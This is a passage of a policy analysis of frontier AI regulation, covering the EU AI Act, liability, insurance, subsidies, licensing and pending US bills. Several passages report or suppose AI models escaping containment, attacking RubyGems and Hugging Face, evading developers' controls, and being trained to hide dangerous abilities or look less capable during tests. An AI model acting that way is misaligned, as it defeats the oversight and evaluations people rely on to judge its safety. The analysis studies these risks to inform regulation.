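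For 16 months, the Act will regulate model providers more tightly than firms that build hiring or credit tools on their models. This is less dangerous than the reverse if Laufer and colleagues are right that a weak rule on deploying firms alone can lead a provider to do less about safety. But the duties on providers are a poor substitute for the postponed rules, because a provider can follow everything in the Code on biological weapons and loss of control while a recruitment firm uses its model to reject qualified applicants.

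The delay may also weaken the pressure that deploying firms put on providers. A firm that must soon prove its hiring tool is accurate has a strong reason to demand test results from the company that trained the model. If it has until December 2027, it can put off asking for them.

Firms that deploy AI still have some duties. Since August 2026 they have had to label deepfakes and tell people when a system is analysing their emotions. The omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that a company that decides its system isn't really high-risk must still register it in a public EU database, because lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop that requirement.

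### Has the Act changed what companies do?

The European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. The Commission's Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

Some independent evidence supports this. The four risk categories in OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the Code makes compulsory, and OpenAI's older framework lacked two of them. So the Code probably changed which risks OpenAI committed to assess. It is much less clear whether the Code changed what OpenAI did, because of the dispute over the company's releases since then.

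The record on containment is discouraging. OpenAI's models attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face after the duty to mitigate systemic risk had taken effect, and Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents. Companies may have taken the duty less seriously while nobody could enforce it. The period since August 2026 will be a fairer test but is still too short to show much.

Critics who want stricter enforcement think the Commission relies too much on what companies tell it. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to learn to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to go on from information requests to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. Uuk has made a similar argument. The criticism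 is fair, though the Commission had to read companies' answers before it could fine them over those answers.

Other critics worry that the Act will deprive Europeans of useful products, but there is little public evidence that its systemic-risk duties have delayed a frontier model. The best-known delays in Europe had other legal causes. In 2024 Apple held back AI features for the iPhone and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its AI assistant the same year after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plans for training on users' posts.

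Companies don't always announce why they release a product late, or that they have decided not to offer it, so some delays may go unnoticed. But a developer deciding whether to leave the EU has to weigh the cost of compliance against its European sales. Even if complying cost 50 times The Future Society's estimate for the largest models, the expense would be small compared with the $2 billion a year the hypothetical developer earns in Europe.

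## Would liability, insurance or subsidies work better than rules?

Safety rules work well only if officials know which precautions to require, and frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Liability avoids much of this problem because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

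In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, the company spent too little on prevention because it would bear only $3 billion of the loss. If courts could make it pay the whole $100 billion, its costs would match society's, and it would raise its spending from $10 million a year to the best level, $100 million.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main forms of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, so the court has to measure only the harm. Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, the company pays only if it took too little care, so the court has to decide how much care was enough. That is as hard for a judge as for a regulator.

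### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that four considerations determine whether liability or regulation works better. For frontier AI, some of them favor liability and others favor regulation.

| Consideration | Liability is better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the government | It does, by a wide margin |
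| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | It can for ordinary accidents, but not for the largest catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify the company and sue it | They often can't |
| Running costs | Few accidents reach court | Liability is probably cheaper, though one large case could take years |

Shavell concluded that liability suits typical private injuries, while governments should directly restrict activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. On that reasoning, courts should mainly handle harm from the travel agency's chatbot, but models that could help someone build a biological weapon need rules.

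Tracing harm to its source is especially hard with AI. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the evidence fits agents from five providers equally well. Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Each provider is only 20% likely, so none would pay. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, under which each provider would pay 20% of the damages.

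Governments can also combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A moderate minimum safety standard restrains a developer with few assets to lose in court, and liability gives a richer developer a reason to exceed the standard. But liability no longer gives that reason if a company can escape it just by showing that it followed the rules. California's SB 813, as first introduced, would have moved toward allowing that defense.

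### When a company cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, and so will take too little care.

Suppose a developer can lose at most $20 billion, and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that risk.

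- For society, the precaution is worth 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million.
- For the developer, it is worth 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million.

The developer will therefore refuse to take a precaution that is clearly worth having, even if the courts work perfectly.

How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, but that many AI startups could not. It takes $20 billion to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Its figures date from mid-2025, when it valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Investors have since valued the company at $965 billion, so it could now probably raise $20 billion too.

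But much larger disasters are possible. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic is worth about 6% of that, and would be worth far less after causing a pandemic.

The insurance article also questions whether ability to pay is the main problem. According to the article, Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably behave much the same if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash for accidents, because they are optimistic and believe they are in a race of historic importance. This is a guess about two people, but if it is right, it weakens the whole case for liability, because larger damages can influence only executives who take rare losses seriously.

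A government could get around the limit on what a company can pay by charging for the risk instead of the harm. Shavell's 2005 survey discusses a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, this would be 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, which the developer could afford. A precaution that halved the risk would cut the tax bill by $500 million, so the developer would gladly spend $300 million on it. But the government would have to know that the risk was 1% and that the precaution halved it, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

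### Punitive damages for near misses

A company may also escape liability because nobody discovers that it caused the harm. The standard economic remedy, which Shavell explains, is to raise the damages in the cases that do reach court. If courts hold the responsible company liable only a quarter of the time, they should set damages at four times the harm.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed applying similar reasoning to catastrophes that no company could pay for. After an accident that could have been much worse, a court would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophic risk the company had taken.

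The developer in the example can't pay $80 billion of the $100 billion harm, so an expected $800 million of harm a year goes unpaid. Suppose it also has a 20% chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If courts added $4 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay another $800 million a year, which would make up the shortfall. If the $300 million precaution halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would cut the developer's expected payments by about $501 million a year, so the developer would take it.

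To set the right amount, though, the court would need to know how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe. If the attack on Hugging Face had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm was $100 million. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the expected harm was $1 million. Experts could defend either figure, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle the matter.

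American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 400 times the compensation, so a legislature might have to create a new kind of penalty.

Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. If a developer's agents escape from a test, the developer may be the only one that knows, and reporting the escape could cost it billions. Even an honest developer would look for the cheapest way to have fewer near misses, which might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. BP, for example, cut its common injuries while neglecting the causes of explosions. Weil's proposal would therefore work best for near misses that closely resemble the disaster it is meant to prevent, and alongside a strict duty to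 report incidents.

### Strict liability

Negligence law gives victims little protection when a whole industry is careless, because courts often compare a company's conduct with the industry's best practices. If no developer contains its prototypes properly, a victim will struggle to show that any one of them was negligent. Strict liability would not require the victim to show negligence.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose an experiment with unreleased agents earns $500,000 in profit but causes an expected $1 million of harm to outsiders, even with every sensible precaution. A careful developer pays for none of that harm under the negligence rule, so it runs the experiment, perhaps hundreds of times. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $500,000 on each experiment and would stop.

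Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the second requirement. The requirement could matter a great deal for AI. A court might consider the activity uncommon if it looked at training, because only a few companies train frontier models, but common if it looked at use, because more than a billion people use AI. Legislators could settle the question instead. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

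For the largest disasters, however, strict liability can work worse than negligence. Suppose a cheaper precaution, costing $150 million, would also halve the 1% risk. Under strict liability, a developer that can lose at most $20 billion would refuse it, because it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $100 million. Now suppose a court would consider the developer negligent without the precaution. If the developer skips it, the expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If the developer takes it, it owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. The developer therefore spends the $150 million to avoid the $200 million expected loss.

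This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions a careful developer would take. Strict liability is therefore more attractive for accidents that a company can pay for. For larger accidents, a negligence rule may work better, especially if a regulator has already specified the minimum level of care.

### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. American states have a similar arrangement in which insurers help pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers.

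Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $20 billion. If one causes the $100 billion catastrophe, all five pay $20 billion each. Halving the risk at that company is then worth $100 million to each developer, or $500 million altogether. As a group, the developers would value the $300 million precaution as much as society does.

The company that has to take the precaution still gains only $100 million, because its own maximum loss hasn't changed, so the whole improvement depends on its rivals. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps form an insurance company together. But each would prefer the other three to do the monitoring. They would also need access to a competitor's secrets, and competition law may limit their cooperation.

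The record of nuclear power supports these doubts. As the insurance article points out, American nuclear operators have had to share each other's excess losses since 1975, but they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. The possibility of having to pay for another operator's accident seems to have been too remote to make them act.

Friedman would set each company's share according to its riskiness, so that a careful company would pay less for harm caused by a careless one. But his suggested formula uses figures such as computing power and revenue from AI, which mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety team would pay the same share as before. A better formula would include the results of outside inspections, but the scheme would then need inspectors who could judge safety, which is one of the difficulties it is supposed to avoid.

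### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a yearly bill. Suppose the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover, which would pay out only after its own $20 billion was gone. At a 1% risk, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $100 million and the developer's own expected loss by another $100 million. The precaution would then be worth $200 million to the developer, twice as much as without insurance but still less than the $300 million it would cost.

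Insurance encourages a company to take precautions only if the insurer notices them and lowers the premium. Otherwise it can make the company more careless, because the insurer bears losses that the company would have tried to avoid. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell's 1986 paper describes an electric company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them than it would with its own $200 million at stake.

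An insurer can check fairly easily whether a developer has installed a safeguard on its servers. Checking how staff respond to a warning would be much harder, because outsiders can't easily see such decisions until something has gone wrong. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let their test continue after a warning.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews many industries to find out when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Insurers are more likely to reduce harm when:

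- each policy is large, because a careful inspection costs little compared with the possible loss (people in the industry told the author that policies above about $100 million get far more attention);
- the insurer specialises in one industry, or is a mutual, meaning that its customers own it;
- the accident would be a catastrophe, so the insurer can't simply wait for claims and adjust its prices;
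- liability is clear and strict, so that lawyers have less room to argue a claim away.

Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance has reduced harm from severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it has done little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and has sometimes made it worse. Insurers can also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who prevent damaging information about customers' security failures from coming out.

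The article finds that insurers price a new danger fairly well once they have identified it. They did badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI may well produce more dangers that insurers haven't thought of. The article argues that neither governments nor markets foresaw the attacks or the closures, so insurers' failure to foresee them is a poor reason to prefer another institution.

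### What a mandate for frontier AI would need

Frontier developers probably won't voluntarily buy enough insurance against catastrophe. A company would pay to cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims, and overconfident executives would see little need for insurance. The insurance article therefore recommends that the law require cover, but only of a particular kind.

The article warns against a mandate that covers many companies and many small accidents, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for this business, perhaps charging too little at first to win customers and collect data, and could exclude the worst risks. The article's preferred mandate would instead:

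- apply to the few largest developers;
- cover the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies leave out, with much higher limits;
- encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together;
- bar pure captives, which are insurers that belong to the company they insure and so leave the risk where it was.

A mutual would partly fix the weakness in Friedman's scheme, because its members would pay premiums every year rather than only after a disaster. If the government approved, they could also inspect each other with less fear of breaking competition law.

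But a mutual with so few members could not spread losses widely. If five developers owned it, a $20 billion claim would cost them $4 billion each. According to the article, outside insurers might refuse to share the risk, or might charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year. For $20 billion of cover, that would be more than $2 billion a year, over ten times the fair premium if the annual chance of a claim that size were 1%. The extra cost would encourage safety only if it fell when a developer became safer, and otherwise it would act as a tax on developing AI.

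Commercial insurance can't cover extinction. The hope in the article is that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also reduce existential risk, which is plausible where the dangers are similar. For disasters too large for private insurers, its author has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge premiums based on risk. This would in effect be Shavell's tax on expected harm, and the expected harm would be just as hard to estimate.

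### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risks. Older business policies often didn't mention AI, so they could cover losses from it by accident. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an AI exclusion it called "absolute" for three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for insurers, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which most businesses carry. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. If a travel agency's chatbot defamed a hotel, for example, a policy with this exclusion probably wouldn't pay.

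The exclusions could apply to many products. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including computer code.

By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026). Neither the lawyer nor Verisk knew how many insurers had added them to policies. Insurers have good reason to be nervous, since the number of AI lawsuits grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited in the same article. But a business that uses AI everywhere may refuse a policy that excludes it, and some insurers may prefer to charge extra to cover the risk.

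The exclusions also leave some cover in place. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, says cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

A deploying firm that loses its insurance cover bears its own losses, so it has more reason to choose a reliable model or to demand that the provider promise to pay for accidents. But if the firm can't afford a large claim, the victims may get nothing.

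The exclusions change much less for catastrophes, which insurers had never really covered. According to the insurance article, standard policies already excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout on any one claim. Insurers are therefore unlikely to act as regulators of frontier AI unless a law creates a market for catastrophe coverage.

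### Paying companies to be safer

Governments can also reward precautions with incentives such as tax credits, government purchasing and public honours. Arbel (2026), a law professor, calls these incentives "catalytic regulation" in a paper of the same name, and argues that they suit American politics because they impose no compliance costs and don't slow anyone down. A senator can present them as an investment in American leadership, without having to defend a restriction on American companies.

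Arbel compares a tax credit for safety research with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Hundreds of new treatments followed. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the Act's tax credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same incentive, and points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%.

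But the credit has to be large enough to change the developer's decision. The $300 million precaution is worth $100 million to the developer, so the government would have to pay more than $200 million to get the developer to take it. That would still be a good bargain for the public, which would avoid $400 million of expected harm. A 20% tax credit would cover only $60 million, so the developer would still refuse.

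The same credit would also reward work the developer was going to do anyway. Suppose it already spends $200 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $220 million. The government then pays $44 million for $20 million of extra research. If the credit covered only spending above the previous year's level, it would cost $4 million. But a company could then postpone spending and concentrate it in one year, or relabel existing work as safety research.

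Companies could easily relabel capabilities research as safety research, because much of the work that makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions, also makes it more useful. Arbel considers this the most serious objection and wants audits to deal with it, but also argues that developers already have so much reason to invest in capabilities that it would be irrational for them to set up an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. That answers the fear that subsidies would speed up dangerous research, but the money could still be wasted, because a company can relabel a project without changing anything its researchers do.

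Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, perhaps 10% of the price. This would be a powerful incentive, because a developer with $10 billion of sales would gain a price advantage worth up to $1 billion a year. Foreign developers would want the certificate too. But the government would pay that amount every year, even to customers of a developer that had qualified without changing anything. The credit would also make AI cheaper, so people would use more of it. And the certificate would have to rely on tests for properties such as resistance to deception, which are still unreliable.

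Government purchasing could cost much less, since officials buy AI anyway. Arbel proposes giving developers with good safety records priority for contracts, faster security clearances and access to public data. Officials could also demand things that ordinary customers don't pay for, such as secure containment of unreleased prototypes. These conditions would influence only developers that want government business, and a government that valued speed more could drop them.

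Public honours cost even less. Arbel cites a federal programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, though part of that gap probably exists because workplaces must already meet the programme's standards to join. An award might help a developer recruit researchers who care about safety, but it is unlikely to persuade the developer to delay a valuable model.

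Subsidies are most useful for research that rivals can copy, because the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Arbel suggests that inventors of safety methods could also license their patents to everyone at modest, fair rates, which would reward them without keeping the methods from competitors. Rules can encourage invention too, as they did with sulphur dioxide controls. But companies had a reasonable idea of what to measure at a power plant's chimney, and AI developers often have no equivalent measure.

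Research on measurement is therefore probably the best use of public money. A reliable test for loss of control would help an insurer set a premium and a court decide whether a developer had been negligent. A developer has little reason to pay for such a test itself if the result might raise its premium or make it lose a lawsuit.

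## Would a power to block models change the incentives?

Licensing would give developers a reason to pay for reliable safety tests themselves. If a company can't release a model until a regulator approves it, the company loses sales every week that it lacks convincing evidence the model is safe.

### How licensing makes evidence worth buying

The hypothetical developer would earn an extra $50 million by releasing a month early. Suppose thorough safety tests take it a month. Without licensing, the tests cost it $50 million in lost sales. Now suppose it needs a licence, and the regulator decides within two months when a developer has tested thoroughly but takes six months when it hasn't, because officials then have to order their own tests.

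| | No licence needed | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release without thorough tests | Immediately | After 6 months |
| Release with thorough tests | After 1 month | After 3 months |
| Effect of testing on the developer's profit | $50 million loss | $150 million gain |

Licensing also changes how competition affects safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions only slow a team down. If companies need a licence to release a model, the one with the best evidence of safety can reach the market first, so competition from a close rival gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly.

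Only the part of the delay that depends on safety has this effect. If every model had to wait six months regardless of the evidence, the developer would lose $300 million and still have no reason to test.

### Who loses when the tests are unclear

Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, as Anthropic found with biological risk. The effect of a blocking power therefore depends heavily on whether the company must prove that a model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.

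Suppose developers want to release 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The tests correctly identify half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, and are inconclusive for the rest.

| | Government must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 5 | 0 |
| Safe models released | 90 | 45 |
| Safe models held back | 0 | 45 |

Making developers prove safety stops every dangerous model in this example, but it also keeps half the safe ones from the public. If each of those 45 safe models would have earned $50 million a month, their developers together lose $2.25 billion a month because the tests aren't good enough, so they would pay a great deal for better ones. If the government has to prove danger instead, a model with inconclusive test results goes on sale, so its developer may prefer the tests to stay inconclusive.

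A power to block models has little effect on incentives if the government would rarely use it. If a developer sees a 2% chance that officials will block its model for six months, its expected loss is only $6 million. Avoiding that loss might justify a few extra tests, but not a month's delay.

Licensing also rewards developers for persuading the regulator, whether or not their models are safe. If it costs $100 million to remove a dangerous ability and $10 million to train a model to hide it during tests, a developer that cares only about profit will hide it. The regulator would need tests that the developer can't see in advance, access to unfavourable internal results, and the power to withdraw a licence after release, as California's DMV can do with driverless cars.

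### From licences for models to licences for auditors

American senators have considered licensing AI models for several years. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework that proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

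Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later proposed a narrower check on releases in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and a developer that released one without taking part in the testing would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score, and one of its stated purposes is to give Congress data for later rules. The minimum fine would also be too low to deter the hypothetical developer from releasing a month early. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September.

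The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that officials could adjust (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The largest must also hire independent verification organizations, private auditors that continually assess a developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards.

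Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license these auditors. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. This would fix a central weakness of the state laws, which let a developer comply by promising very little.

Under the July text, it is the auditor that needs a licence rather than the model. A developer with excellent evidence therefore doesn't get to market sooner, as it would in the example above. Its main reason to gather evidence is to satisfy the auditor and the Under Secretary. (Trahan revised the bill in November, which may have changed some of these terms.)

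The bill handles internal accidents better than California's SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. The definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and it would clearly cover the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defines a developer's spending on AI, which includes security and evaluation as well as training. If the strictest duties depend partly on spending, a company near the threshold could avoid them by cutting its safety budget. Lawmakers could prevent this by excluding safety work from the total.

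According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill gives auditors broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since no auditor could pay for a $100 billion catastrophe and few would accept the work if they might have to. But a merely careless auditor would pay no damages, so the bill would have to rely mostly on the threat of losing a licence to keep auditors careful. The bill also exempts assessment reports sent to the Under Secretary from public records requests, so outsiders would struggle to tell a careless auditor from a good one.

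The bill's effect on state law has been the hardest part to settle. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on their use alone (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its override was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. The override matters because states can act before Congress does. In November California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, which a federal law might stop it from adopting.

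### Monitors inside the companies

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

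Monitors could make a large difference to internal deployment, where outsiders rarely see a violation. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for skipping tests on an internal model was $15 million, because the developer had a 5% chance of being caught. If an on-site monitor raised that chance to 50%, the expected penalty would be $150 million, and the developer would run the tests.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar examiners and points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in defence contractors' factories. It would combine the examiners with government hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A riskier model would need stronger safeguards, and the examiner would check that the company had them. Without such a standard to enforce, an examiner could still report a loss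 of control, but could do little about a company that was taking a large risk within the law.

### The SAFE AI Act and the growth of capabilities

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The government could use emergency powers to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check companies' work. The federal rules would be "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections.

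The government would have to show that a model is dangerous to use the emergency power, so on its own the power would do little to make evidence of safety valuable. The outline also includes a more unusual power, to limit the growth of AI capabilities. The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention this second power, and they are still seeking advice on the text of the bill, so much of how it would work is still undecided.

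Officials who want to block a particular model need evidence about that model, which may already be running inside the company. A limit on growth could instead apply before anyone had built a dangerous model, and it could cover internal prototypes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call this kind of policy "pacing" and define it as moderating when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

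A legal limit on capabilities could weaken the race between companies. If the law holds every company at the same level for a year, a company that has reached that level gains nothing by cutting corners and can use the time to make its model safer. Companies below the limit would still have a reason to hurry until they reached it. If the law spread what would have been one year of progress over three, researchers would also have three times as long to study each new generation of models.

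The difficulty is measuring capability. A limit on the computing power used in training would be fairly easy to enforce but would track capability only loosely, as the thresholds in current laws do. A limit on test scores would track capability more closely but would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are.

Most of the outline's measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, the measures would not apply until December 2028. AI can change a great deal in that time. OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating for its models rose from "High" to "critical" in seven months of 2026.

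Some delay is reasonable because officials have to write rules and hire people who can apply them, but it could make the race worse for a while. If the limit on growth started from the level each company had reached after 18 months, every company would have a strong reason to advance as fast as possible before then. Congress could avoid this by setting the starting level on the day the law passed. It could also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers immediately, because neither depends on a test of safety. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline of 180 days for its main rules, which suggests that officials could do much of the preparation in less than 18 months.

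### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

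The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the government would have to prove this to a court, and that the evaluators would not need a licence.

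Anthropic's draft takes its thresholds for harm from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer has to assess and disclose. The draft instead uses them to determine when the government can stop a model. It also requires the danger to be imminent, which California's definition does not. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be extremely dangerous, but a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent if the attack was a year away and nobody could identify the attacker.

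The draft would therefore do little to make evidence of safety valuable. A developer would rarely expect the government to win such a case, and an evaluator's most worrying findings would be the most likely to prompt one. The word "use" in the draft may at least let the government act against a model that a company runs only internally.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. One reason could be that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in*). The draft would also override some state laws.

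Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, but said the bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In November its chief executive published new principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. That view is hard to reconcile with a bill that would so rarely require them to.

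The table compares the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the SAFE outline and Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Private auditors with a federal licence | Outside reviewers | Evaluators that register but need no licence |
| State law | An earlier draft overrode laws on development for three years | States may go further | Overrides some state laws |
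| Stage | Introduced in July and sent to House committees | Outline published, text still to come | Never introduced, under revision |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

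If officials can block a model before a court rules, a mistaken decision costs the hypothetical developer $300 million during a six-month court case. If they must persuade a court first, a dangerous model could be on sale for those six months, unless the court grants a temporary order. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

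None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then expire. The MONITOR Act was introduced only a month before that date. The sponsors of both bills will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

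### What federal agencies already do

The government already reviews some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). This was a considerable change for an administration that had spent months dismissing the risks of such models. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities.

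A voluntary review can find a fault that the developer missed, and a developer that wants to be careful would welcome it. But if the review delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would cost the hypothetical developer about $50 million, and a rival could decline to be reviewed. The White House Accord has the same weakness.

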